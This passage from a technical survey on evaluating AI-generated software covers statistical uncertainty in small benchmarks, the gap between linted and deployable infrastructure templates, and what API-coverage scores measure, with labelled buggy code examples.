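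The Mono2Sls paper instead compares the single agent's pass rate on the applications it deployed with Mono2Sls's pass rate on all six, and reports a gap of roughly 32 points. On the three applications that the single agent deployed with DeepSeek, Mono2Sls with the same model passed 32 of 55 tests (58.2%), a gap of about 24 points. With Sonnet, the single agent deployed a different three, on which Mono2Sls passed 44 of 61 tests (72.1%), a gap of about 38 points. Mono2Sls has a large advantage in both cases, but the single figure of 32 doesn't show how much that advantage depends on which applications the single agent happened to deploy.

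The team does compare the full and reduced versions on the same applications. On the three that both deployed, the full system passed 61.7% of the tests and the reduced one 38.3%.

Claude Code's 61.2% includes results from two applications that failed to deploy even after the template repairs. Experts fixed those as well, and the team then tested all six. If every test for those two had counted as failed, Claude Code would have passed between 32 and 64 of the 121 tests (26.4% to 52.9%), depending on which two they were. Mono2Sls got no repairs, so its lead on unaided output was at least 13 points, compared with the published 5.

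The repairs also affect the comparison between Claude Code and the single agent, which got no deployment fixes. The two passed the same number of tests on the shopping cart and the bookstore. Claude Code passed 55 more tests overall, 12 of them on the airline application and 43 on the three applications that the single agent failed to deploy.

### How much six applications can settle

Even if the published 5-point gap between Mono2Sls and Claude Code is accurate, removing a single application can reverse it. Mono2Sls passed 80 tests and Claude Code 74. They tied on two applications, Mono2Sls won by ten tests each on the bookstore and the online shop, and Claude Code won by five and nine on the other two. Claude Code would lead 69 to 65 without the bookstore, or 68 to 64 without the online shop.

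The standard error of the difference would be about 6 points if the 121 tests were independent, but tests of the same application are not. If creating a booking fails, the tests that read, change or delete that booking fail too. Mono2Sls reports this in its tests of background jobs, some of which failed because an earlier step, such as taking payment for a flight, had failed before the job could start.

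*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction for grouped test items, called a clustered standard error. If the results within a group always rise and fall together, the correction treats the whole group as one observation, and if they are unrelated it changes nothing. The calculation for Mono2Sls and Claude Code goes like this:

1. For each application, take the difference in tests passed, such as +10 for the bookstore or −9 for the airline.
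2. Subtract the difference that the overall average would predict, which is 6/121 of a test for each test in that application.
3. Square the six results, add them, take the square root and divide by 121.

This gives a standard error of about 14 points for a 5-point difference, so the tests give almost no evidence about which system writes better code. The true standard error may be even larger. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups.

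The comparison with the single agent is much more conclusive. With either model, Mono2Sls did at least as well on all six applications, and usually far better. This result doesn't show which part of Mono2Sls caused the difference, because the single agent also had vaguer instructions and no final check.

Each system also converted each application only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A score averaged over six applications instead of 500 problems would probably vary more.

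*EvoWeb* (2026) offers a closer comparison. It tests Sonnet 4.6 and other models on 32 web applications, and Sonnet 4.6's grade had a standard deviation of about 0.025 over three runs. If chance affects each application independently, the same noise per application would give a standard deviation of about 0.06 with six applications. That is about as large as the gap between Mono2Sls and Claude Code, though the estimate is rough because the two benchmarks set different tasks and three runs are too few to measure variation well.

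A few extra runs might not have settled the order either. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and repeated each combination of agent and model 52 times. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

The Mono2Sls team acknowledges that it did not measure this variation. It expects less variation than in open-ended code generation, because its code analysis gives the same result on every run and each agent has explicit instructions, but it says that only repeated runs could confirm this. The argument is reasonable for Mono2Sls but does not apply to Claude Code and Cursor, which had no code analysis and worked from a prompt with six short instructions.

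Ranking the tools by how many applications passed every test would also change the order. Claude Code and Cursor each had two, the to-do list and the coffee shop, while Mono2Sls had only the to-do list. A developer who cares about complete applications could reasonably prefer either commercial tool, although both had expert help with deployment.

The tests are another source of doubt. The online shop has 26 endpoints and only 29 tests, so most endpoints can't have had more than one or two tests each. On the shopping cart, no system passed more than 5 of the 15 tests. That application may be unusually hard to convert, or GPT-5.4 may have written tests that check for something the contract doesn't require, and the experts may have missed it.

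The bookstore results are odd too. Claude Code, Cursor and the single agent with DeepSeek all passed exactly 5 of its 16 tests, while Mono2Sls passed 15 with either model. A single obstacle that blocks most of the tests, perhaps a login step or a record that later tests rely on, seems more likely than three systems each making ten or more separate mistakes and ending up with the same score. If so, most of Mono2Sls's ten-test lead comes from one fault. Running the tests for both applications against the original backends would help explain these scores, because a test that the original program fails is probably wrong.

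## What linters catch and what only a deployment shows

The 13 applications in the Mono2Sls study that failed to deploy all had valid templates. Many deployment failures depend on something outside the files or on how two of them fit together. The booking service could fail in the same way. Suppose a model has written this template and code for its POST request (without the check for overlaps, for brevity):

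```yaml
# template.yaml
Transform: AWS::Serverless-2016-10-31
Resources:
  Bookings:
    Type: AWS::Serverless::SimpleTable
  CreateBooking:
    Type: AWS::Serverless::Function
    Properties:
      CodeUri: src/
      Handler: app.create_booking
      Runtime: python3.13
      Timeout: 10
      Environment:
        Variables:
          TABLE: !Ref Bookings
      Events:
        Post:
          Type: Api
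          Properties:
            Path: /bookings
            Method: post
```

```python
# src/app.py
import json, os, uuid
import boto3

table = boto3.resource("dynamodb").Table(os.environ["TABLE_NAME"])

def create_booking(event, context):
    booking = json.loads(event["body"]) | {"id": str(uuid.uuid4())}
    table.put_item(Item=booking)
    return {"statusCode": 201, "body": json.dumps(booking)}
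```

AWS uses the template to create a table and a function, and to run the function when a POST request for /bookings arrives. `!Ref Bookings` stands for the table's name, which AWS generates when it creates the table. Both files are well formed, but every booking request to this service will fail.

### Four kinds of static check

Static checking starts with parsing, which turns a file's text into a nested structure. Parsing fails if a quotation mark is unmatched or, in YAML (the format of this template), if the indentation is inconsistent. A shopping list in YAML would also parse, so successful parsing shows only that the text follows the language's grammar.

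Schema validation checks the structure against a list of the settings each part may have and must have. If the model had written `Timout: 10`, the file would still parse, but this check would reject it because AWS functions have no such setting. Cloud providers add and withdraw settings, so a file that was valid last year may fail today.

A type check confirms that each value is of the right kind. `Timeout: ten` fails because the setting takes a number. In program code, a type checker follows values between functions and can report when one returns text where another expects a number. It can do the same for infrastructure written in an ordinary programming language with AWS's Cloud Development Kit, the tool that *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) covers. But it would miss the earlier mix-up of minutes and hours.

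Linters also check for known mistakes, such as using an undefined variable or giving a variable a name that AWS reserves. Each rule describes one pattern, so a clean result means the file contains none of the mistakes the linter's developers thought of.

### What the files leave out

In the booking service's first fault, the template calls a setting `TABLE` while the code reads `TABLE_NAME`. Each name is fine in its own file. When AWS loads the function, Python can't find `TABLE_NAME` and stops, so the caller gets a 502. A tool that compared the two files could catch this, and the last agent in Mono2Sls makes comparisons of this kind. Such a tool could not catch every mismatch, because a program can build a setting's name while it runs.

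The second fault is that the template gives the function no permission to write to the table. Once a developer corrects the name, the function loads and tries to store the booking, but AWS denies the request. Permissions can also be set outside the files. A company may forbid some of its developers to create tables, so the same template deploys for one developer and fails for another.

Some values, such as the table's name, don't exist until AWS creates the resource. Even a check written for one particular task can give the wrong result because of this. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) had to correct checks in an older benchmark that rejected code because the checks depended on values unknown before deployment.

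Other failures depend on what already exists in the cloud. AWS storage bucket names must be unique across all customers, so `bookings-data` is unavailable if another customer already uses it. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan et al., 2025) found that GPT models often picked generic bucket names and failed to deploy for this reason. Models also gave outdated identifiers for machine images, the disk copies from which AWS starts a virtual server. Linters don't flag these identifiers because their format is correct.

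General rules also can't determine what the user wanted. A template that deletes bookings after seven days is valid even if the user wanted them kept for seven years. An evaluator can check whether a template matches the user's intent without deploying it, but only by writing requirements for each task.

### False alarms

Linters also flag code that works. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a template had to pass yamllint, which checks YAML formatting, and then cfn-lint before the team sent it to AWS. yamllint rejected templates for spaces inside square brackets, which are harmless in YAML. cfn-lint flagged a text-substitution command with nothing to substitute, which is untidy but does no damage. These two issues made up 6% of all errors in the study.

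Three quarters of the reported problems with spaces came from one model, o3-mini, which kept adding the spaces even after the error messages showed where they were. Its deployment rate therefore includes templates that AWS never received. The effect is probably small for the other models.

Human-written files fail linters too. To build their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues collected about 850 templates of manageable length from AWS's samples and GitHub, and only 465 passed cfn-lint. Many of the others had presumably worked for someone, perhaps under an older version of AWS's rules.

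The problem is worse with security scanners, which are linters with rules about risky settings. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives the example of a model whose code averages eight warnings per resource. The model may write insecure code, it may write more infrastructure in each file, or the scanner may flag almost any template. Running human-written code through the same scanner helps separate these explanations, but earlier studies had not made this comparison.

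Whether a warning matters can also depend on what the system is for. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one of the rules that generated templates broke most often forbids opening port 80 to every internet address. The rule makes sense for an internal database server, but a public website may need that port open. On average, the templates passed 75.3% of the security rules, but only 20.2% of templates passed every rule that applied to them. When a template must pass every rule, one questionable warning can fail it even if it is otherwise sound.

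### From source files to a first answer

A deployment check has more steps than the word suggests, and different faults appear at each one.

| Step | What happens | Faults that first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| Install | A package manager downloads the libraries | A library that does not exist, or two that need conflicting versions of a third |
| Build | A compiler or bundler produces a program that can run | Code that does not compile, or a compiler too old for a library |
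| Create resources | AWS or Docker creates databases, networks and accounts | Names already in use, missing values, refused permissions |
| Start | The program reads its settings and opens a port | Missing settings, or a database that is not ready |
| Health check | The evaluator repeats a simple request until it succeeds or time runs out | A crash soon after start-up, or a server on the wrong port |
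| Real request | A client asks the service to do its job | Refused writes, wrong data formats, wrong results |

The order varies by platform. Lambda loads a function only when it needs to run it, so AWS would report that the booking service had deployed successfully, and the wrong setting name would show up at the first request.

Timing can also change the result. Docker Compose can start a database before the service that uses it, but by default it does not wait for the database to accept connections. If the service gives up after failing to connect, the same deployment may fail on a slow machine and succeed on a fast one. An evaluator who allows ten seconds for the health check will also record more failures than one who allows two minutes.

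A health check usually calls an endpoint such as GET /health, which many programmers write to always return 200. Such a check shows that the process is running and can answer over HTTP. It doesn't show whether the service can reach its database or whether it rejects double bookings.

One of the three applications that Grynets and colleagues deployed is a voting app. Users vote on a page written in Python, which puts each vote in a queue. A background worker written in C# moves the votes from the queue to a PostgreSQL database, and a second page, written in JavaScript, displays the totals. If the worker had the wrong database password, the voting page could keep accepting votes while the totals never changed. The study's test covers the whole route by submitting a vote and then looking for it on the results page.

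Even a real request can be a weak test. For another of the applications, the test requests the list of users and expects an empty list, because the database has no users. The team takes this as evidence that the web page, backend and database can all reach each other, but a backend that always returned an empty list would also pass. Such a backend was unlikely here because people had written the application. In a fully generated application, the tester should add a user first.

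### Infrastructure benchmarks that stop before deployment

Most benchmarks for generated infrastructure as code use Terraform, a tool that works with many cloud providers. Its `validate` command checks a configuration against the provider's schema. `plan` resolves the connections between the configuration's parts and lists what Terraform would create, and `apply` creates it. `plan` finds some faults that `validate` misses, such as a reference to a missing file, but it cannot show that the cloud provider will accept the request.

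The first such benchmark was IaC-Eval, which Kon, Liu and colleagues presented in 2024. It has 458 tasks, each with a description in English and rules for what a correct plan must contain. A program passes if `plan` succeeds and the plan satisfies the rules. The best model, GPT-4, passed 19.36% of the time, compared with 86.6% on a benchmark of Python functions. The rules rejected roughly half of the programs that had passed the `plan` step.

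Kon and colleagues chose not to deploy anything because even simple configurations can take minutes or hours, and because a successful deployment doesn't show that the user got what they asked for. The second reason justifies checking intent, but not skipping deployment. Their rules also have gaps. When a database connection needs a set of permissions, the rules check that the set exists and is not empty, but not what it allows. This check could miss faults much like the booking function's missing permission.

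Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, ran the benchmark's reference solutions, and only 59% passed `plan`. A model that had reproduced every reference solution exactly would have failed about four tasks in ten. Kon and colleagues had tested these solutions, so later changes to Terraform and its AWS schema may explain some of the failures.

Jouini updated 186 of the tasks in 2026 and counted failures at each stage:

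| Model and set-up | Failed `validate` | Failed `plan` | Failed intent | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 144 | 7 | 9 | 26 (14.0%) |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 (41.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 (62.4%) |
| GPT-4o with documentation search | 27 | 19 | 9 | 131 (70.4%) |
| The same, with up to three repairs | 8 | 7 | 14 | 157 (84.4%) |
| The same, with the intent rules in the prompt | 1 | 9 | 3 | 173 (93.0%) |

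With repairs, the number of GPT-4o programs that fail to meet the user's intent rises from 9 to 14, partly because more programs get as far as that check, which Jouini calls "failure promotion". The number reaching the check rises from 140 to 171, and the share of those that fail it rises from 6% to 8%. A count of failures at one stage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of programs that reached that stage.

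The last row is not a fair score, because the model could read the marking scheme. Eleven of the 14 intent failures disappeared once the model had the rules, so most of them probably came from requirements that the original request did not make clear. Some SWE-bench tests also checked for requirements that the task description did not make clear.

Repairs also have limits. GPT-4o passed 83% of its tasks within two attempts and failed 16% after using all four. When a model invents a setting, the error message typically shows that the setting is invalid but doesn't include the right one, so unless the model has learned the correct name, it can only guess again.

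*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) ran `validate` on each configuration, then ran `plan` only on those that passed. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of valid configurations, 85.3%, but did worse overall than Claude Opus 4 because only 73.1% of those passed `plan`. For Opus 4, the figures were 80.4% and 88.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that passed both commands, which is 62% for GPT-5.4 and 71% for Opus 4.

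CodeLlama 13B, a much smaller model, had the highest `plan` rate of the seven models, 93.9%. But it had only 132 valid configurations, compared with 435 for GPT-5.4, and these were probably for the easier tasks. The paper concludes that validity does not predict whether `plan` will succeed. That is true of the models' ranking, but partly because each model's `plan` rate covers a different set of tasks.

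### Templates on a real AWS account

Zhang and colleagues did deploy the generated templates in their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval. It has 153 tasks covering 58 AWS services, each with a request in English and a working reference template. They chose CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, because it groups everything a template creates, so one command can delete it all. A template had to pass yamllint and cfn-lint, then deploy successfully in an otherwise empty AWS account.

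When a template failed, the model received feedback and tried again. At each stage, the first two messages named only the kind of error, and up to four more included the full error text. The success rates in 2025 were:

| Model | First attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8% | 86.9% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 56.9% | 61.4% |
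| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% | 68.0% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 66.2% | 72.1% |

These models are old, and current ones would probably do much better on the first attempt. The more lasting result is that a valid template can still fail to deploy. Of the templates that passed both linters, 42.7% failed when the team deployed them.

That figure also needs a human comparison, and the construction of the benchmark provides a rough one. Of the 465 human-written templates that passed cfn-lint, the team kept only 200 after trying to deploy them, so at least 57% failed. Published templates often assume that the user already has a network or a login key, and the test account had neither. The team also gave that account as few permissions as possible, which may have stopped some templates that would have deployed elsewhere.

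Generated templates had a similar problem. The most common error, at 14.7% of the total, was a parameter without a value. A parameter is a field that the user fills in at deployment, such as the email address for notifications. If the request didn't mention an address, the model was arguably right to leave the field empty, since a real user would have filled it in. The automatic test didn't supply an address, so it recorded a failure. If the model had invented one, the template might have deployed but sent notifications to the wrong address.

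The first-attempt rates therefore underestimate how many templates a person could have deployed and overestimate how many did what the user wanted. For a random sample of 51 tasks, an engineer listed the required resources and their essential settings. After all rounds of feedback, 58.8% of templates had every required resource, 40.5% had every required setting, and 25.2% had both.

The way the team wrote the tasks may explain part of that low figure. The requests deliberately left out implementation details, while the lists named particular settings, so a model could choose a reasonable alternative and fail. In Jouini's study, about 80% of the GPT-5.4 programs that passed `plan` also met the intent rules. Nekrasov and colleagues got a similar share after giving their model structured documentation: 75.3% of programs were technically valid, and 62.6% were both valid and met the intent. Differences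 in models and tasks presumably explain some of the gap between 80% and 25%, but much of it could come from how strictly each team defined intent.

### Projects that build and tasks that remain unfinished

Deployment rates for ordinary web pages are now so high that they barely separate the best models. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, includes a benchmark in which models write web pages from a list of requirements. The team builds each project in a Docker container. If it runs, an AI agent works through a checklist in a browser. The model completes a task only if it passes every item. These are the February 2026 results for React and Vue, two popular toolkits for interactive pages:

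| Toolkit and measure | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| React: projects built | 100% | 65% | 95% |
| React: checklist items passed | 71.0% | 49.4% | 70.7% |
| React: tasks completed | 34.6% | 17.2% | 39.7% |
| Vue: projects built | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Vue: checklist items passed | 77.1% | 53.8% | 74.3% |
| Vue: tasks completed | 32.7% | 24.5% | 46.9% |

Across all toolkits in the build test, 98.0% of GLM-5's projects built and ran, but it completed only about a third of the React and Vue tasks. More of its React projects built successfully than Claude Opus 4.5's, but it completed fewer React tasks. On Vue, it passed slightly more checklist items than Opus 4.5 but completed far fewer tasks, so its failures were spread over more projects.

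The build rate was more informative for the older model. GLM-4.7 built 70% of its Vue projects and completed 24.5% of the tasks, so it completed about 35% of what it built. GLM-5 completed 32.7%. By this calculation, the whole improvement on Vue came from more projects building. On React, the same calculation gives 26% for GLM-4.7 and 35% for GLM-5, so the projects that built also worked better. All the build rates are multiples of 5% but the task rates are not, which suggests that the two tests used different sets of projects, so these calculations are rough.

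### Why deployment rates are hard to compare

Allowing repairs changes the deployment rate the most. Claude 3.5 deployed 30.2% of its templates on the first attempt and 91.6% within ten, and both Claude models reached 98% when a cloud engineer could add advice. Any of these figures could be reported as the model's deployment rate. The engineer wrote the advice with the reference template at hand, so the 98% reflects what the model can do with expert help more than what it can do alone. In the multi-service study, GPT Codex 5.3 got two of three applications running on the first build. The third needed Rust compiler 1.88 instead of 1.85 because one of its libraries no longer supported the older version. Whether the result is two or three out of three depends on whether that change counts as help.

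Studies also stop checking at different stages. When Zhang and colleagues tried their method on the IaC-Eval tasks, Claude 3.5 succeeded on 79.7% of first attempts, compared with 30.2% on their own benchmark. The rate was higher partly because the IaC-Eval templates are shorter, but also because the researchers checked only the syntax this time.

Whether a deployment succeeds depends partly on what the account or machine already contains. A template that relies on a network it never creates will fail in an empty account but might work in a developer's own account, which may already have one. Similarly, a program may run on a developer's laptop because a library it needs is already installed there. A container avoids this problem but still depends on the hardware. Grynets and colleagues ran everything on an Apple laptop with an ARM processor, and the model's Docker files didn't provide for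 building on one kind of processor and running on another, so success there doesn't guarantee success on a server with an Intel chip.

Local tests can also miss problems that matter in the cloud. In both applications with a separate backend, the model opened the backend's port to the host machine, although the original developers had kept it internal. This does not affect the test on a laptop, but on a public server it could let strangers send requests directly to the backend. The team did not test logins, error handling, heavy use, or whether data survived a restart.

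Nekrasov and colleagues replaced AWS with LocalStack, an emulator that imitates most AWS services on one machine. They therefore needed no AWS accounts, faced no AWS request limits, and could not create something expensive by accident. Runs are also more repeatable because they don't depend on a particular account's settings. But some of the faults that only a real deployment exposes are in those settings, so an emulator can miss them. For instance, a bucket name that another AWS customer has already taken would still be available on an empty emulator.

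Cost may not be a strong reason to avoid testing on the real cloud. Zhang and colleagues spent $35.21 on AWS for their whole study and $230.75 on the models. Their tasks were small, however, averaging seven resources each, and some services, such as managed databases, charge as soon as they are created.

Cleaning up after a test deployment can be more trouble than paying for it. If a Terraform deployment fails halfway, it can leave behind resources that someone has to find and delete by hand. Until they do, no other bucket can use a leftover bucket's name, and a leftover server counts toward the account's limit, so the next template may fail. The results could therefore depend on the order in which an evaluator tests models in the same account.

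## What an API-coverage score measures

A service can start and answer its health check but still lack half of its required endpoints. An API-coverage score is supposed to reveal this, but researchers use the name for two different measures, one of a generated service and the other of a set of tests.

### Two scores with the same name

For a generated service, API coverage is the share of required endpoints that the service has:

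implementation coverage = required endpoints found in the service / all required endpoints

This is the recall half of the F1 score from the six-application study, so extra endpoints don't affect it.

For a test suite, meaning a collection of tests, API coverage is the share of documented endpoints that the tests call:

test-suite coverage = documented endpoints that receive a request / all documented endpoints

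Suppose a model builds the booking service but omits DELETE /bookings/{id}, one of the three endpoints in the contract, and the test suite sends requests to all three. Implementation coverage is 2/3, but test-suite coverage is 3/3 because it counts every contract endpoint the tests send a request to, even if the endpoint is missing from the implementation. If the model adds the endpoint and the tester removes the deletion tests, implementation coverage rises to 3/3 and test-suite coverage falls to 2/3.

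Neither formula measures whether a reply is correct, so an agent in *Mono2Sls* (2026) could generate nearly every required endpoint but pass only about 34% of the tests.

### What a test suite touches

Test-suite coverage comes in several strengths. Corradini, Zampieri and colleagues (2021), in *Restats*, present a tool that computes eight versions from a contract and a log of the test traffic:

| Coverage of | What counts as covered |
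|---|---|
| Paths | A test sends a request to the path, with any method |
| Endpoints | A test sends a request to the path with the documented method |
| Parameters | A request includes the parameter |
| Parameter values | A request uses the value (only for parameters with a fixed list of values) |
| Status codes | The service returns the code |
| Status-code classes | The service returns a success and an error (one of the two gives 50%) |
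| Request formats and response formats (two scores) | A message uses the format, such as JSON |

One example is a pet shop service with seven endpoints on four paths. The test suite sends five requests: two to GET /pet, two to POST /pet, and one to PATCH /pet, which isn't in the contract. The suite therefore covers two of the seven endpoints (29%) and one of the four paths (25%).

One of the POST requests leaves out a required field, and the service crashes and returns 500. POST /pet still counts as covered, and the crash raises its status-class coverage from 50% to 100% because the test suite has now triggered an error as well as a success.

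The tool also ranks test suites by level. A suite that calls every path reaches level 1, and one that calls every endpoint reaches level 2. Level 5 requires every documented status code, level 6 every documented response field, and level 7 every meaningful sequence of requests. A test would need such a sequence to catch the double booking from the first section, which takes two POST requests for the same slot. An OpenAPI contract has no place to list meaningful sequences, so nobody can compute level 7 from the contract alone.

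Status-code coverage could still help a tester find that bug. The contract allows POST /bookings to return 409, but a fresh deployment of the faulty service never does, so no test suite can reach 100% coverage on that deployment. A tester who saw only the percentage might blame the tests, but looking into the missing 409 would uncover the double booking.

Calling every path is easy. Corradini, Zampieri and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs*, ran three automatic test-writing tools on eight services. The tools tied on path coverage for seven of the eight services, but never on status code coverage.

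Even the stricter versions measure which parts of the API the tests call, not what the tests check. *RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer et al., 2026) makes this objection to using coverage to judge tests written by language models. A script that sent every documented request and ignored the replies could get full marks for paths, endpoints and parameters.

### How an evaluator matches endpoints

To compute implementation coverage, an evaluator lists the endpoints in the generated service and matches them to those in the contract, usually by requiring the same method and path. But developers name path parameters differently, and frameworks use different notation for them. The contract's `/bookings/{id}` might appear as `/bookings/{booking_id}` in FastAPI, `/bookings/<int:booking_id>` in Flask or `/bookings/:bookingId` in Express. All three should match, so the evaluator first normalises the paths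 by replacing each parameter with the same placeholder, giving `/bookings/{}`.

Small mistakes in this step can change the score. *CCR* (2026) describes a project that converted 713 endpoints into commands for automated cybersecurity work. The project's normalising pattern recognised only parameters with lowercase names, so it matched `{userid}` but not `{userId}`. As a result, the reported share of correct paths, 86.7%, was too low.

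The list of generated endpoints can come from the source code. A script searches for the markers that frameworks use to register an endpoint, such as `@app.post` in FastAPI. This works even if the service won't start, but it has trouble with code like this:

```python
# main.py
app.include_router(router, prefix="/bookings")

# rooms.py
@router.get("/{booking_id}")
def get_booking(booking_id: int):
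    return load_booking(booking_id)

# @router.delete("/{booking_id}")   to do

@router.post("", status_code=201)
def create_booking():
    pass
```

The service has GET /bookings/{booking_id}, but its code never contains that path as a single string, so a script that searches for the whole path misses it. A script that joins the prefix to the rest of the path but doesn't skip comments will count a DELETE endpoint that appears only in a comment. A script that finds the POST endpoint will count it as implemented, although its function is empty and the endpoint returns 201 without storing anything.

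A language model can follow the prefix from one file to another. *OOPS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a model work out which files refer to which and then read the related files together. Across 12 services, this method identified endpoints with an average F1 score above 98%.

Another way to get the list is to send requests to the running service, which avoids problems with comments and prefixes, but the replies can be ambiguous. GET /bookings/17 returns 404 if either the endpoint doesn't exist or it works and there is no booking 17. A 401, which means the client must log in, suggests that the endpoint exists, unless the service checks logins before it matches the path to an endpoint.

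A missing endpoint can also look real. Many web applications have a catch-all rule that returns the home page for any unknown path, with status code 200. Others redirect unknown paths to a login page. Mazhar, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *OASIS*. They built a program that sends requests to a running service to check a contract describing it. A person then examined 214 endpoints that were absent from the services' own lists but seemed to exist when requested. Of these, 76 (36%) did not exist, and the other 138 were real endpoints that the lists had omitted.

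Some services also report failure in an unusual way. Part of Koel, a music server in the same study, returns 200 for failed requests and puts the error message in the body. A program that reads only the status code counts each of these failed requests as a success.

Mazhar and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 30 services with 2,213 endpoints. A model that read only the source code found 99.0% of the endpoints on average. Sending requests to the running service left that figure almost unchanged, at 98.9%, but raised the share of response fields identified from 73.8% to 98.0%. Reading the code may therefore be enough to find the endpoints, but someone has to run them to learn what they return.

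No method of finding endpoints helps if the service names them differently from the contract. If a model calls its paths `/reservations` instead of `/bookings`, coverage is zero out of three. That score is fair if other programs need the paths in the contract, but misleading if the user only asked for a working website.

### Replies with the right shape

The next check is whether the replies fit the contract. An OpenAPI contract can include a schema for each reply, which lists its fields and the type of each. A program called a validator compares the actual reply with the schema. This is the schema for a booking:

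```yaml
type: object
required: [id, room, start, end]
properties:
  id: {type: integer}
  room: {type: string}
  start: {type: string, format: date-time}
  end: {type: string, format: date-time}
```

The empty POST function above would fail this check, because it returns 201 with no booking in the body. So would a reply that left out the room or gave the id as text. But suppose a user requests GET /bookings/17 and gets this:

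```json
{
  "id": 18,
  "room": "123B",
  "start": "2026-12-07T15:00:00Z",
  "end": "2026-12-07T14:00:00Z",
  "owner_email": "someone.else@example.com"
}
```

The reply passes because it has all four required fields, each of the right type. But it contains the wrong booking, the booking ends before it starts, and the reply reveals another user's email address. Schemas allow extra fields by default, so a contract that forbade them would have caught the email address. The times would still pass, because a standard schema cannot require one field to be later than another.

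A validator also can't check whether the service should have sent that kind of reply. RestTestGen, one of the automatic tools that Corradini and colleagues tested, accepts any status code in the 200s or 400s when it sends a valid request, and separately checks the body against the schema. A booking service that rejected every booking with a 400 whose body matched the schema would pass both checks.

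It also cannot enforce business rules, such as the one against double booking, because OpenAPI contracts omit them, as Kogler and colleagues point out.

The contract may also be wrong. Mazhar and colleagues found 117 cases where their live checks disagreed with a service's existing contract, and a person who examined them judged the contract wrong in 107. When a model is asked to build a service from a contract, any mismatch is the model's error because the contract defines the task. But if the task is to copy an existing program and the contract comes from that program's outdated documentation, a faithful copy will fail.

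### Coverage, deployment and correctness in RepoGenesis

RepoGenesis, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues released in January 2026, reports implementation coverage, deployment and test results for the same projects. It has 106 small web services, 76 for training models and 30 for evaluation. Of the 30 evaluation services, 22 are in Python and 8 are in Java.

Six of the 30 come from GitHub. For the other 24, researchers wrote the requirements, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference program and the tests under their supervision. Three language models scored the tests, and a person stepped in when their scores were more than three points apart on a ten-point scale.

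For each service, the model gets a document that describes the endpoints, data formats, errors and network port, along with a list of libraries. It must write the whole project, including a script that starts it. The benchmark has three scores:

- pass@1 is the share of projects that pass every test on a single attempt.
- The deployment success rate is the share of projects that install their libraries and start without errors.
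- API coverage is the share of required endpoints in each project, averaged over the projects.

Peng and colleagues describe API coverage as the share of endpoints implemented "with correct functionality", but their appendix describes a weaker check by a script that never runs the service. The script searches the requirements for endpoints, which may appear as lines such as "POST /api/users", as rows in a table, or only as features such as "User Login". It then searches the source code for the framework's routing marker and the path. As worded, the rule does not require the marker and the path to be on the same line. Because the script doesn't run the service, the team can compute coverage for projects that don't start.

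They tested four open-source agents and three commercial coding tools. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old:

| System | Python: coverage | Python: deployed | Python: pass@1 | Java: coverage | Java: deployed | Java: pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCode | 36.00% | 16.50% | 1.95% | 10.50% | 28.50% | 0.85% |
| MS-Agent | 69.00% | 12.00% | 9.50% | 66.50% | 16.00% | 5.95% |
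| MetaGPT | 73.04% | 13.00% | 2.85% | 74.14% | 54.00% | 2.10% |
| Qwen-Agent | 60.50% | 17.00% | 12.65% | 60.00% | 28.00% | 7.80% |
| Antigravity | 60.00% | 13.64% | 19.17% | 27.59% | 50.00% | 17.82% |
| Cursor | 73.91% | 68.18% | 22.15% | 68.97% | 75.00% | 20.10% |
| Copilot | 69.57% | 95.45% | 23.67% | 68.10% | 62.50% | 21.45% |

MetaGPT, which assigns roles such as architect and engineer to several agents, had slightly higher API coverage than Copilot on Python. But 13% of its projects deployed, compared with 95% of Copilot's, and its pass@1 was about an eighth as high. On Java, it had the highest coverage of any system in the table and the second-lowest pass@1.

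Deployment explains only part of this. When Copilot used GPT-5 mini instead of Claude, its Python coverage (70.43%) and the share of its projects that deployed (90.91%) barely changed, but its pass@1 fell from 23.67% to 1.25%. Judged only by coverage and deployment, the two models would have seemed about equally good.

Training can also widen the gap between coverage and pass@1. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples of agents producing complete projects that compiled and ran. Its Python coverage rose from 30% to 63% and its deployment rate from 5% to 30%, but its pass@1 reached only 4.4%. The team had selected the examples for running, not for passing tests, and the model improved mostly at producing complete projects that run.

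The comparison between open-source agents and commercial tools is less reliable. Only the open-source agents had instructions not to look at any test folder, though that doesn't mean the commercial tools saw the tests. The commercial tools also had to build all the projects one after another, so they could carry a fix from one project to the next.

### Why the projects failed

Peng and colleagues sorted 277 failures into three categories:

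| Category | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Files that disagree with each other, for instance about data formats | 109 (62.6%) | 30 (29.1%) |
| Poor overall structure | 45 (25.9%) | 27 (26.2%) |
| Wrong or missing libraries | 20 (11.5%) | 46 (44.7%) |

The difference between the languages is probably due in part to when errors appear. A Java project with one missing library doesn't compile, so no test can run. A Python program may run until it reaches the line that needs the library, so other faults can appear first.

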